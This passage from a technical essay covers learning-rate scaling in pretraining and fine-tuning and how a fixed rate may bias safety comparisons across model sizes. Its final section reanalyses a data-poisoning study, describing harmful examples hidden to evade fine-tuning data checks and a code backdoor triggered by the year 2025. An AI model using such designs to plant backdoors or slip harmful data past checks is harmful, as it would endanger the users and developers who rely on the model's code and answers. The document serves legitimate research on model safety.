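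Using muP did not remove the effect of run length. In a 50-million-parameter muP model, the best learning rate still fell as training grew from 25 to 100 billion tokens. When Bjorck and colleagues repeated the same 25 billion tokens two or four times, the best rate fell much as it did with fresh text. Adding epochs (passes through the data) therefore counts as lengthening the run.

For models with at least 760 million parameters, the effects of size and length were easier to separate. Bjorck and colleagues fitted the rule

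best learning rate ∝ N^−0.23 · D^−0.32

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. They fitted it to models of up to 2.7 billion parameters, and it predicted the best rates for a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model well. Under this rule, a model ten times as large needs 0.59 times the learning rate, and a run ten times as long needs 0.48 times the rate. Pretraining projects often increase both together. The best rate then falls to 0.28 of its original value, and more than half of that decline, measured on a logarithmic scale, comes from the longer run. Applied to the two models in *Depth Memory*, the rule predicts a fall to 0.59 of the smaller model's rate, not far from the 0.66 that the parabolas suggest, although the smaller model is below the range of the fit.

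At constant depth, the number of parameters grows roughly with the square of the width. If the best learning rate scales as the −0.23 power of parameter count, it therefore scales as about the −0.46 power of width. This is close to the 1/√n scaling with width n that Haas and colleagues found for GPT-style transformers. Seo and colleagues measured a much steeper decline for their transformer, a tenfold drop over a fourfold increase in width.

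Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch & Duration*, offer an explanation for the effect of run length. In their experiments at Apple, with three random seeds per setting, the best rate fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps when the batch size was constant. When they used more tokens by enlarging the batch instead of adding steps, the best rate hardly changed. They treat training as a random process in which small batches add noise. A longer run at the same batch size gives the noise more time to accumulate, and a lower rate compensates. They use "effective learning rate" to mean a rate rescaled for run length, not the size of a step relative to the weights.

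They also tuned the learning rate and other settings separately for 13 types of module in a 50-million-parameter model. When all modules shared the best global settings instead, the model needed 2.3 times as much training to reach the same loss.

Safety comparisons that fine-tune every model on the same data for the same number of steps avoid confusing the effect of model size with that of run length. But how much a fixed learning rate distorts their results could still depend on the run length they chose. A short experiment and a long one could therefore produce different size trends even if both measured them correctly.

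### Learning rate and weight decay act together

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In the usual version of AdamW, the learning rate η also scales this shrinkage:

w ← (1 − ηλ) · w − η · u

Here w is a weight, λ is the decay setting and u is Adam's normalized update. The updates tend to make the weights grow and the decay makes them shrink, until the two balance at a weight size proportional to √(η/λ), regardless of the starting size. Each update has a size of about η, so its size relative to the weights settles at a value proportional to √(ηλ). Quadrupling either the decay or the learning rate therefore doubles the relative size of the update.

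Fan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Layerwise Scaling Rules by Proper Weight Decay Tuning*, swept learning rate and weight decay together. The best combinations formed a diagonal ridge, where higher weight decay required a lower learning rate, and models along the ridge reached almost the same final loss. A model's best learning rate therefore depends on its weight decay.

This complicates muP, which lowers the learning rate of wide hidden layers and so weakens their weight decay too. As a result, when Lingle (2024) used a standard decay of 0.1, the best base rate rose from 0.004 at a width of 128 to 0.016 at widths of 512 and 2048. In runs on 20 billion tokens, *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) found that LLaMA models needed "independent" weight decay, which multiplies each weight by 1 − λ whatever the learning rate, for the learning rate to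 carry over well.

Fan and colleagues proposed a different correction. They divided the hidden-layer learning rate by the width, as muP does, but increased the decay setting with the square root of the width. The best base learning rate and base decay then stayed the same across LLaMA-style models with widths from 256 to 2048, or about 19 to 500 million parameters, in runs of 20,000 steps. Independent decay, by contrast, amounts to increasing the standard setting in proportion to width. Each correction worked in its own experiments, and the right rule may depend on the architecture and the length of the run.

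Seo and colleagues got good transfer without any such correction, and removing weight decay changed their loss by at most 0.4%. Their test lasted only 2,000 steps, which they note is too short for the decay to take full effect. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calculates that weights approach their balanced size over about 1/(2ηλ) steps. With a decay (λ) of 0.1 and a learning rate (η) of 0.000015, this is 327,680 steps, longer than many complete pretraining runs. Doubling the learning rate doubles the relative step well before that point, but increases it by only about 41% well after.

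Two models with the same learning rate and weight decay therefore don't take the same relative steps throughout training. At the start, a model four times as wide takes relative steps about twice as large, because its initial weights are smaller. This difference fades as both models approach balance, where the relative step depends on the learning rate and weight decay but not on width.

The slow approach to balance also makes the best rate hard to predict. Researchers commonly assume it follows a power law (a straight line on logarithmic axes), and *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) fits the best rate as a function of model and data size. Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the assumption on 12-layer GPT-2-style models with widths from 256 to 2048, or 22 to 707 million parameters. They trained on 5 to 100 billion tokens, at learning rates a factor of two apart.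 The best rate fell as model size and data increased, but less steeply at larger scales, so extrapolating from small runs gave rates that were too low.

In one test, Yang, Zhang and colleagues predicted the best learning rate for the 707-million-parameter model from smaller models, using about 21% of the computation of the full run. The predicted rate raised the final loss by 0.003, which would have taken 7.9% more computation to make up. When they extrapolated the measured relative step instead of the learning rate, the loss rose by 0.001, equivalent to 2.2% more computation. Their explanation is that long runs favor rates so low that the weights take much of the run to reach balance, and until they do, a higher rate is needed to produce the same relative step. They held the weight decay and the embedding learning rate constant, so the exact curve may differ under other recipes.

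### Why these results do not carry over directly to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from trained weights and usually lasts hundreds or thousands of steps. At a learning rate of 2e-5 and a weight decay of 0.1, the weights would need about 250,000 steps to approach a new balance, and a thousand steps of decay would shrink them by only 0.2%. Weight decay during fine-tuning can therefore have almost no effect, but the decay used in pretraining still matters because it helped set the size of the weights.

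For example, GPT-3's developers used a learning rate of 6e-4 for the 125-million-parameter model and 1.2e-4 for the 6.7-billion-parameter one, both with a weight decay of 0.1. If both models came close to balance at those rates, typical weights in the larger one would be about 2.2 times smaller (the square root of 5), and the same fine-tuning rate would change them 2.2 times as much relative to their size. This ratio is calculated rather than measured, and it ignores the decline of the learning rate late in training. Scaling the learning rate or weight decay differently would have produced a different ratio, so two model families with identical widths could respond differently to the same fixed fine-tuning rate.

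The rules relating learning rate to run length fail badly when extrapolated to fine-tuning. For a model with 1 billion parameters and a dataset of 3 million tokens, the formula fitted by Bjorck and colleagues gives a learning rate of about 0.01, roughly 500 times a fine-tuning rate of 2e-5. The formula comes from runs of at least 25 billion tokens that trained models from scratch. In Lingle's 24-layer experiments, the learning rate took 10,000 steps to warm up to its peak, which is longer than many entire fine-tuning runs.

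Models with a low pretraining loss can also differ a lot in how far their weights have moved. Bjorck and colleagues estimate that the original 7-billion-parameter Llama model was trained at about 2.6 times its best learning rate, and that this raised its loss by at most 0.027. A safety measure could be more sensitive than the loss to a learning-rate difference of that size.

On small datasets, the best learning rate can depend on whether it is selected by training loss or held-out loss. The 2,000-step runs by Seo and colleagues went through their data about seven times. Under muP, a base rate of 1.0 gave the lowest loss on the training text, but 0.1 gave the lowest loss on held-out text. Fine-tuning for several epochs on a few thousand examples also risks memorization, so selecting the rate by training loss could result in much stronger fine-tuning than selecting it by held-out loss.

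## What fine-tuning sweeps show in Llama and Qwen models

Learning-rate sweeps on released models test fine-tuning directly instead of extrapolating from pretraining, but far fewer of them cover several sizes from one family. Two that do, both using Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen models, reached different results. Thinking Machines found in 2025 that the best learning rate falls steeply with width in Llama but hardly at all in Qwen. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) found that the same LoRA learning rate was best for all sizes in both families. Much of this evidence comes from LoRA, where the learning rate affects a model's outputs less directly than in full fine-tuning.

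### How LoRA sets the size of a step

LoRA adds the product BA to each weight matrix W, usually multiplied by a constant α divided by the rank r:

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

The experimenter chooses α, and both studies mostly used 32. If W is an n × n matrix, A is r × n and condenses n inputs into r numbers. B is n × r and expands those r numbers into n outputs.

A and B together hold 2rn numbers, compared with n² in W, so the trained share is 2r/n. At rank 16, this is 1.6% for a width of 2048 and 0.4% for a width of 8192. Real models also contain non-square matrices, but the pattern is similar. At rank 64, O'Neill and colleagues trained a number of parameters equal to 4.40% of the total in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and 3.07% in an 8-billion-parameter one.

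An experiment that uses the same rank for every model therefore trains a smaller share of the parameters in larger models. This does not make their fine-tuning weaker, because the share limits how much the addition can store, and small datasets rarely reach that limit. How far each step moves the model depends on the learning rate, α and the starting values of A and B.

Dividing BA by r removes most of the effect of rank. BA is a sum of r products, each combining one column of B with one row of A. All r products start from the same random distribution, so Adam's first step changes each by the same expected amount. Dividing the sum by r turns it into an average, whose expected size does not depend on r. Early in training, Thinking Machines' learning curves for different ranks were so close that the team suspected a bug. Over complete runs, the best learning rate varied by less than a factor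 of two between ranks 4 and 512.

In the usual setup, A starts with random values of about 1/√n and B starts at zero, so the addition has no effect at first. While B is zero, changing A doesn't affect the output, so the first step changes the output only through B. As B grows, changes to A affect the output more, so the effective learning rate rises during training even if the configured rate stays constant. By the end of the longer runs at Thinking Machines, B had a larger spectral norm (the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector) than A.

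Four settings control this process: α, the starting scale of A, and the learning rates of A and B. Thinking Machines shows that with Adam, and a negligible ε, only two combinations of them matter:

- α × (starting scale of A) × (learning rate of B) sets the size of the first updates.
- (starting scale of A) ÷ (learning rate of A) sets roughly how many steps it takes to transform A.

Most experiments use one learning rate for both matrices. Doubling α and halving that rate leaves the first combination unchanged but doubles the second, so α and the learning rate are not interchangeable. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) reports sweeps of α and the learning rate on Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. As α rose, the best learning rate and the lowest achievable loss both fell. Two LoRA experiments with the same learning rate but different values of α therefore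 do not train their models equivalently.

### Where width enters a LoRA step

In full fine-tuning, an aligned Adam step changes a layer's output by about η · n, where η is the learning rate and n is the layer's width. With LoRA, the change from the first step doesn't depend on width. The random values in A shrink as 1/√n, which offsets the larger number of inputs, so each of the r numbers that A produces starts with a size of about 1 at every width. Changing each entry of B by η then changes the output by about α · η.

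Width matters once A starts to change. Each entry of A also changes by about η, in a direction that aligns with the inputs, so each of A's r outputs changes by about η · n. B's entries are still only about η after one step, so the resulting change in the layer's output is about α · η² · n.

At a learning rate of 3e-4 and an α of 32, the part from B alone is about 0.0096 at any width. The part from A and B together is about 0.006 at a width of 2048 and 0.024 at 8192. These figures assume full alignment and cover only the first few steps, but they show how width can go from a minor influence to the main one across the widths of real models.

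Chen and colleagues derive the same two terms formally, under the simplifications that also underlie their 1/n rule for full fine-tuning. To keep the larger term constant as the width grows, the learning rate for this setup must fall as 1/√n. (If B starts with random values and A with zeros, the rule is 1/n.)

In theory, a fixed learning rate can distort a LoRA comparison across model sizes as much as a full fine-tuning comparison, even though LoRA needs a smaller correction to the rate. At a fixed rate, quadrupling the width quadruples the term α · η² · n, just as it quadruples the output change in full fine-tuning. Halving the learning rate cancels this increase because the term depends on the square of the rate.

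### Fourteen models on one dataset

To measure how the best learning rate depends on model width, Thinking Machines swept the learning rate for 14 Llama and Qwen models on Tulu3, a public instruction-following dataset. The team ran every sweep with both LoRA and full fine-tuning and held the learning rate constant within each run. It then fitted one formula to all the results, with a separate width exponent for each model family, a multiplier for LoRA, and an extra exponent in case the best rate for LoRA varied differently with width.

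For each candidate formula, the team estimated each model's loss at the predicted learning rate by interpolating between the tested rates. They compared formulas by the sum of these losses rather than simply by how close the predicted rates came to the lowest point of each sweep, so models whose loss hardly changes with the learning rate had little influence on the result.

The best LoRA rate came out at 9.8 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, and the extra exponent came out at zero. LoRA and full fine-tuning thus had the same width dependence within a family. In its documentation, Thinking Machines gives the formula with rounded constants:

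LoRA learning rate = 5e-5 × 10 × (2000 / width)^P

P is 0.781 for Llama models and 0.0775 for Qwen models. Leaving out the factor of 10 gives the rate for full fine-tuning. The last column of this table shows how an experiment with a fixed LoRA rate of 2e-4, chosen here as an example, compares with the recommendation for each model:

| Model | Width | Rate from the formula | 2e-4 as a multiple of that rate |
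|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2048 | 4.91e-4 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3072 | 3.58e-4 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4096 | 2.86e-4 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 8192 | 1.66e-4 | 1.20 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1024 | 5.27e-4 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2048 | 4.99e-4 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-14B and 32B | 5120 | 4.65e-4 | 0.43 |

Public configuration files give the widths of several of these models. Qwen lists 2048 for Qwen3-1.7B, and copies on the model-hosting site Hugging Face list 2048 for Llama-3.2-1B and 3072 for Llama-3.2-3B. The site also hosts a 28-layer Qwen3 model with a width of 1024, which appears to have the shape of the 0.6-billion-parameter version. O'Neill and colleagues give 5120 for both of the largest Qwen models. For Llama-3.1-8B, Thinking Machines' *Sweep case study* recommends a rate of 0.0002856, which matches the formula's result at a width of 4096.

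In the Llama family, the recommended rate falls threefold between widths of 2048 and 8192. The fixed rate of 2e-4 is well under half the recommended rate for the 1-billion-parameter model and 20% above it for the 70-billion-parameter model. If a safety measure changes with the learning rate over this range, the larger models would look more susceptible for that reason alone. In the Qwen family, the recommended rate falls by only 12% over a fivefold increase in width. The fixed rate is lower than the formula recommends for every Qwen model, but by nearly the same factor, so it should distort the size comparison only slightly.

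No single correction works for both families. Applying the Llama exponent to Qwen models would cut the learning rate by a factor of 3.5 as width increases from 1024 to 5120. Relative to the smallest models, the largest would then train at about a third of their recommended rate, which could hide a real increase in susceptibility with size.

The formula also doesn't cover model families other than Llama and Qwen. The current function, Thinking Machines' *tinker_cookbook.hyperparam_utils.get_lr*, returns an error for any other model.

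### A later sweep with a flat optimum

O'Neill and colleagues at the AI company Baseten tested nine models: six from the Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and three Llama models, with 1, 3 and 8 billion. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples from each of four customer tasks, for one pass through the data. With LoRA, they tried five learning rates from 3e-5 to 3e-3, each about three times the last, at four batch sizes. With full fine-tuning, they tried four learning rates at two batch sizes. They planned 1,008 runs.

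Fitting the same kind of formula that Thinking Machines used gave a LoRA exponent statistically indistinguishable from zero in both the Llama and Qwen families. The best LoRA learning rate stayed at about 1e-3 across all sizes. Using that rate everywhere raised the loss by less than 0.01 compared with tuning the rate separately for each case.

The two studies agree more closely on Qwen than they appear to from their reported learning rates. O'Neill and colleagues lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve during each run, so a peak of 1e-3 corresponds to an average of about 5e-4. This is close to the constant rate that the formula gives for Qwen models.

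The newer study could hardly have detected the older one's trend in Llama models, even though their results seem to conflict. Its Llama models only double in width, from 2048 to 4096, and the formula predicts a 1.7-fold fall in learning rate over that range. On a logarithmic scale, that is less than half the gap between neighboring rates in the sweep. Doubling the formula's rates to allow for the cosine decay gives 9.8e-4, 7.2e-4 and 5.7e-4 for the three Llama models, and the nearest tested rate to each is 1e-3. Interpolating between the tested rates recovers some of the lost detail, but three model sizes provide little data for fitting a trend. The study also has no Llama model as wide as the 70-billion-parameter one, for which the formula predicts the lowest rate.

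The estimates for full fine-tuning are even less certain. O'Neill and colleagues put the exponent at 0.27 for Qwen, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.75, and at 0 for Llama, with an interval from 0 to 0.97. Each interval includes the value that Thinking Machines published for that family. Thinking Machines gives no intervals for its exponents, which it estimated from about seven models per family if the 14 models were evenly divided.

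The older study's practical check is no more decisive. Thinking Machines tested six learning rates on Llama-3.1-8B, and 3e-4 gave the lowest loss, close to the formula's 2.86e-4. But the neighboring tested rates were 1e-4 and 1e-3, so 3e-4 was also the closest tested rate to 5e-4, which is roughly what a formula with no width dependence would have recommended.

The failed runs are better evidence that size matters. At the highest LoRA rate, 3e-3, O'Neill and colleagues excluded 38 runs because fine-tuning had not improved on the original model's loss. Llama-3.1-8B failed at that rate in all 16 combinations of dataset and batch size. Another 24 runs, mostly of Qwen models with 4 billion parameters or more and the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, ended with a loss well above the lowest they had reached.

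O'Neill and colleagues attribute this to larger models having lower optimal learning rates, which is in tension with their finding that the optimum barely changes with model size. The best rate may be nearly constant while the highest usable rate falls with size, much as the range of stable rates narrowed with width in the pretraining sweeps by Seo and colleagues. A fixed rate could then be close to the loss-optimal one for every model and still leave larger models closer to breaking down.

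Parameter count does not seem to be a better guide to the best learning rate than width. O'Neill and colleagues also tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. It has 30.5 billion parameters but the same width as Qwen3-1.7B. The best LoRA rate was 1e-3 in 13 of 16 combinations, and the best full fine-tuning rate was 3e-5 in six of eight, in line with the other Qwen models.

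Another rule in the Thinking Machines library, *tinker_cookbook.hyperparam_utils.get_full_finetune_lr_multiplier*, makes the full fine-tuning rate proportional to one over the square root of the parameter count, regardless of family. Going from 1.7 to 30.5 billion parameters would cut the rate about fourfold. For dense Qwen models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, this rule implies a sevenfold cut, while the width formula implies a 12% cut. An experimenter could take either rule from the library and describe the learning rates as scale-adjusted, even though the two rules adjust them by very different amounts.

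### Exponents that theory does not explain

The width formula fits the theory poorly. Chen and colleagues predict an exponent of 1 for full fine-tuning and 1/2 for LoRA when B starts at zero:

| Exponent | Value | Fall in the best rate when width quadruples |
|---|---|---|
| Theory, full fine-tuning | 1 | 4-fold |
| Theory, LoRA with B starting at zero | 1/2 | 2-fold |
| Llama sweeps, both methods | 0.781 | 2.95-fold |
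| Qwen sweeps, both methods | 0.0775 | 1.11-fold |

The Llama exponent falls between the two theoretical values, and the Qwen exponent is far below both. Theory also predicts different exponents for LoRA and full fine-tuning, but Thinking Machines found the same one for both.

Neither study explains why the families differ. The theory assumes that a layer's inputs and error signals have the same size in narrow and wide models, and pretraining may have made this truer of one family than the other. The models also differ in depth, and a fitted exponent includes the effects of depth and every other difference that grows with width. Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B have the same width, so the formula assigns them the same rate, whatever effect the larger model's extra parameters have. The exponents are safer to treat as descriptions of particular families than as measurements of the effect of width.

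The constant ratio between the best learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning is just as puzzling. If the best rate fell as 1/√n for LoRA and as 1/n for full fine-tuning, the ratio would grow as √n and double between widths of 2048 and 8192. Thinking Machines tried another derivation, which treats full-rank LoRA as equivalent to full fine-tuning and gives a ratio of n/(2α). When α is 32, that ratio is 32 at a width of 2048 and 128 at 8192.

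Earlier documentation from Thinking Machines recommended these same factors, 32 for Llama-3.2-1B and 128 for Llama-3.1-70B. The current version uses 10 for every model because that proved accurate in experiments. The old advice could have created a size trend by itself, because anyone who used it to convert full fine-tuning rates would have trained the 1B model at 3.2 times the rate that the newer factor gives, and the 70B model at 12.8 times.

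Goel (2025) offers a partial explanation in *LoRA Training Dynamics* of why the ratio does not depend on width. In a rank-1 addition, A is a single row of n numbers that starts in a random direction. In a wide model, this direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient's strongest direction, so the first updates make little progress. A calculation based on those updates predicts a ratio proportional to n. But plain gradient descent quickly turns A toward the strongest direction. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the alignment rose sharply within a few steps. Once A is aligned, a LoRA step makes about as much progress along the gradient as a full fine-tuning step, and the ratio no longer depends on n.

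Goel acknowledges that this does not account for the factor of 10, and the derivation uses plain gradient descent instead of Adam. In another test, Goel started A in the gradient's strongest direction instead of a random one. LoRA's best learning rate then matched that of full fine-tuning over 100 steps on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. This suggests that, at least in short runs, the higher LoRA rate partly makes up for a badly aligned start.

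The factor may also depend on α. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* reports a factor of about 10 at an α of 16, and attributes LoRA's need for higher learning rates to α being set too small. With LoRA at 2e-5, the best rate for full fine-tuning, the best α was at least 256 in all four combinations of model and dataset. Thinking Machines, by contrast, could not improve on its standard settings, which included an α of 32.

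O'Neill and colleagues report a typical ratio of 33 with an α of 32, but they chose both optima from coarse grids. Neighboring rates were about a factor of three apart, so the ratio could only take values such as 10, 33 or 100. Their results therefore support Thinking Machines' finding that LoRA needs a much higher rate at every size, but don't establish how much higher.

### Batch size, run length and data

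A model's best learning rate may differ between fine-tuning setups. For example, a common rule for Adam is to raise the learning rate with the square root of the batch size. Suppose random differences between batches dominate the gradient. Averaging over four times as many examples halves this noise. Adam divides the gradient by its typical size, which the noise largely determines, so the useful part of each step doubles. But the same dataset provides a quarter as many steps, so total progress halves unless the learning rate doubles.

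Thinking Machines describes the result as perfect scaling, meaning that with small batches, the learning curve depends only on the learning rate divided by the square root of the batch size. Under this rule, an experimenter who cuts the batch size from 32 to 8 to fit the largest model in memory has in effect doubled its learning rate. That model would then be trained differently from the smaller ones for a reason unrelated to width, even if their learning rates were set to the same value.

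According to *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), Krizhevsky first proposed scaling the learning rate with the square root of batch size for plain gradient descent, but later work found that for this optimizer a linear rule fits small batches better. Researchers took up the square-root rule again for Adam, partly because it worked well for training BERT, an early language model. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the rule as only a local approximation because the best learning rate stops rising once batches are large enough.

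In experiments with a 30-million-parameter model, *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) found that the best learning rate rose much less with batch size than the rule predicts. Increasing the batch from 1 to 1,024 examples should raise the best rate 32-fold, but a factor of about 3 worked better. In the fine-tuning data from O'Neill and colleagues, going from a batch of 8 to 64 should raise the best rate 2.8-fold, but it rose about 1.6-fold for the smaller Qwen models and not at all for Llama. Thinking Machines warns that the rule does not always hold in fine-tuning and says it is not confident in its advice on batch size.

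LoRA's effective learning rate starts low and rises as its B matrix grows. A short run ends before much of that rise, so it needs a higher configured rate. Based on preliminary evidence, Thinking Machines suggests about 15 times the full fine-tuning rate for runs of under roughly 100 steps, and 10 times for longer ones. The runs by O'Neill and colleagues lasted between 78 and 625 steps, depending on batch size, which may be another reason their best LoRA rate was higher than the formula's.

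Short runs could also introduce a width effect that would partly even out in longer runs. At a learning rate of 3e-4, steady updates take about 74 steps to add up to the size of A's starting values at a width of 2048, but only 37 at a width of 8192, where those values are half as large. In a 50-step run, A would have changed substantially in the wider model but not yet in the narrower one. Neither study tested this directly. The effect would matter most for safety experiments that fine-tune on a few hundred examples.

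The best learning rate also depends on the data. O'Neill and colleagues found that datasets with more tokens per example favored higher rates. Across their four datasets, this changed the best rate by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4 for LoRA and 1.8 to 2.1 for full fine-tuning. Switching datasets can therefore change the best full fine-tuning rate more than the formula predicts for doubling the width of a Llama model. The formula comes from one instruction dataset, and the best rate for a narrow collection of harmful examples may be different.

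The sweeps for other large models are too small to add much evidence about width. For DeepSeek V3.1, Thinking Machines' *SL Hyperparameters* lists only four runs. At rank 4, the test loss was 0.4826 at a learning rate of 4e-4 and 0.4904 at 1e-3. This is weak evidence against using 1e-3 for every model, but two runs at one rank can't show which learning rate is best.

### A small difference in loss can hide a larger one in behavior

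Both studies choose learning rates by loss, and the loss changes little near its minimum. Thinking Machines reports that, across different datasets, batch sizes and ranks, its formula's learning rate gives a loss less than 0.5% above the lowest loss in a sweep. If the lowest loss is 1.7, that is an increase of less than 0.0085.

In tests on two Qwen models with the learning rate held at 1e-3, O'Neill and colleagues found that changing α from 32 to 16 or 64 raised the loss by less than 0.01. The first updates are four times as large at α = 64 as at α = 16, so the loss was a poor indicator of how strongly fine-tuning had initially changed the model.

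Loss can still help predict performance on the task in the training data. O'Neill and colleagues had an AI judge score 220 combinations of tasks and fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. With the model, dataset and fine-tuning method held constant, lower loss generally went with better scores. Rank correlations ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that lower loss always went with a better score. The relationship did not hold between model families. Before fine-tuning, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size on some tasks but received lower scores from the judge.

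Safety measures usually concern behavior outside the training task, and loss on that task is a weaker guide to such behavior. O'Neill and colleagues compared AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer, each at the learning rate that gave it the lowest loss. Muon's loss was only marginally lower and scores on the customer tasks were about even, but its models kept more of their general instruction-following ability on all four datasets. The comparison covers only eight fine-tuned models and varies the optimizer, so it does not show how much a change of learning rate would matter.

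Schreiber and Goldstein's GPT-4o experiment is more relevant to safety, because it found that a lower learning rate reduced misalignment far more than coding performance. But they cut the rate to 0.03 times the default, a far larger change than the threefold difference the formula gives between the narrowest and widest Llama models. Neither sweep of Llama and Qwen models measured misalignment or harmfulness. We therefore don't know how much a fixed learning rate biases safety comparisons across model sizes, even for Llama, where the formula gives the clearest reason to expect a bias.

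## Data-poisoning experiments with one learning rate at every size

Bowen and colleagues measured harmful behavior across 24 models with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, using a fixed learning rate of 5e-5. Combining their results with the fine-tuning sweeps gives a rough estimate of how much of the size trend they reported could be due to the learning rate.

### How the experiment worked

Data poisoning means putting a small amount of harmful or corrupted material into a model's training data. Bowen and colleagues tested it on eight model series: Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 1.5, Qwen 2, Gemma, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Their developers had already trained all of these models to behave safely, for example by refusing harmful requests.

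There were three datasets of 5,000 examples each:

- Harmful QA mixes passages from books with helpful answers to harmful requests. It represents someone who hides harmful examples among harmless ones to get past a company's checks on fine-tuning data.
- Sentiment Steering mixes the same kind of passages with hostile commentary about Joe Biden, which the model Claude 3 wrote in the style of a Fox News personality. It represents a company that curates its data badly.
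- Code Backdoor consists of web programming tasks. The answers are safe when the prompt gives the year as 2024 and contain a security hole when it gives 2025. It represents sabotage through material planted on the web.

Harmful examples made up 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of each dataset, so each model trained on at most 100 of them, each used once per epoch. Training ran for five epochs (6,250 steps) with a batch size of 4. At a harmful share of 0.5%, about one step in 50 included a harmful example. The learning rate started at 5e-5 and fell linearly to zero. To save memory, Bowen and colleagues used LoRA at rank 16 and compressed the frozen weights to 4 bits each.

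After each epoch, they tested the models on new prompts and had GPT-4o mini rate the answers. For Harmful QA, the score runs from 0 to 1 and is highest for specific, convincing answers to harmful requests. The other two scores run from −1 to 1. In Code Backdoor, for example, −1 means good, safe code, 0 means a useless answer, and 1 means good code with the security hole. The main measure, the learned score, is the score after fine-tuning minus the score before it.

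### The size trend

Bowen and colleagues estimated the trend by regressing the learned score on the logarithm of the number of parameters. Each series had its own baseline, so the slope reflects differences between larger and smaller models within a series, not differences between series such as Llama and Qwen. A positive slope means that larger models learned more of the harmful behavior.

| Dataset | Slope after epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | p-value after epoch 5 |
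|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | 0.037 | 0.062 | 0.056 | 0.061 | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| Sentiment Steering | 0.021 | 0.032 | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Code Backdoor | 0.017 | 0.029 | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.024 | 0.129 |

The axis ticks in the published plots are spaced by factors of about 2.72, which suggests natural logarithms. If so, a model with ten times as many parameters ended with a learned score about 0.145 higher on Harmful QA, 0.092 higher on Sentiment Steering and 0.055 higher on Code Backdoor.

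The evidence is strongest for Harmful QA. For Code Backdoor, the p-value of 0.129 means that a slope at least this far from zero would occur about 13% of the time if size made no difference. Even the smaller p-values may be too low. In the text, Bowen and colleagues describe their standard errors as clustered by model, but in the table caption they describe them as clustered by model series. If they clustered by series, there were only eight clusters, and standard errors based on so few clusters tend to be too small.

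Later accounts describe the result less carefully. In *GPT-4o Guardrails Gone* (2024), a summary for a wider audience, Bowen and colleagues say the increase is statistically significant and present in all three datasets. *Subliminal Corruption* (2025) treats the trend as established. It also credits Bowen and colleagues with finding that sleeper-agent behavior is harder to remove from larger models, but that result is from Hubinger and colleagues. Bowen and colleagues call their own evidence on how easily such behavior can be planted "inconclusive but suggestive".

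### How strong 5e-5 is at different widths

The formula that Thinking Machines fitted to its Llama and Qwen sweeps gives a recommended LoRA learning rate for each width. The rate that Bowen and colleagues chose is well below all of these recommendations:

| Width | Recommended for Llama | 5e-5 as a percentage of it | Recommended for Qwen | 5e-5 as a percentage of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2048 | 4.91e-4 | 10.2% | 4.99e-4 | 10.0% |
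| 4096 | 2.86e-4 | 17.5% | 4.73e-4 | 10.6% |
| 5120 | 2.40e-4 | 20.8% | 4.65e-4 | 10.8% |
| 8192 | 1.66e-4 | 30.1% | 4.48e-4 | 11.2% |

Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 models have a width of 4096 at 8 billion parameters and 8192 at 70 billion. The ratio of the learning rate used to the recommended rate was therefore about 1.7 times as high for the larger model as for the smaller one.

The percentages are unreliable because the formula comes from a different setup, and the most important difference is the small batches used here. Under the square-root rule for batch size, a formula that suited batches of 128, for example, would need its rates divided by 5.7 for batches of 4. The recommended Llama rates would then be about 5.0e-5 at a width of 4096 and 2.9e-5 at 8192, so 5e-5 would be right for the 8-billion-parameter model and too high for the 70-billion-parameter one. O'Neill and colleagues found a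 much weaker effect of batch size, so the right rates are probably somewhere between the formula's original values and these lower ones.

None of this changes the ratio of 1.7, because the batch size, decay schedule and number of steps were the same for every model and would move all the percentages together. But where the learning rate falls relative to the best one still matters for interpreting the results, because a rate far enough above the best one can damage a model and lower its harmfulness score.

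The runs were also long enough for any effect of width to appear. In LoRA, width matters once the A matrix has changed substantially. At a constant learning rate of 5e-5, the accumulated updates to A would be as large as its initial values after about 310 steps at a width of 4096 and 220 steps at 8192. The first epoch lasted 1,250 steps, so any such effect should already have been present at the first evaluation.

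The ratio of 1.7 is only an estimate. Thinking Machines published its formula in 2025, but Bowen and colleagues used older models, including Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. In the theory by Chen and colleagues, the best LoRA rate falls with the square root of width, which would make the ratio 1.4. O'Neill and colleagues found that the best LoRA rate did not change with size, which would make the ratio 1, though none of their Llama models was wider than 4096.

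### A prediction for Llama and Qwen

If the formula is right and the learning rate drove the size trend, the trend should be much steeper in the Llama series than in the Qwen series. The smallest model in the study has 1.5 billion parameters, which matches a Qwen 2 model with a width of 1536. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2 model has a width of 8192. Between those two sizes, the ratio of 5e-5 to the formula's recommended rate for Qwen rises by only 14%. For Llama, the ratio rises by 72% over a much smaller range of sizes.

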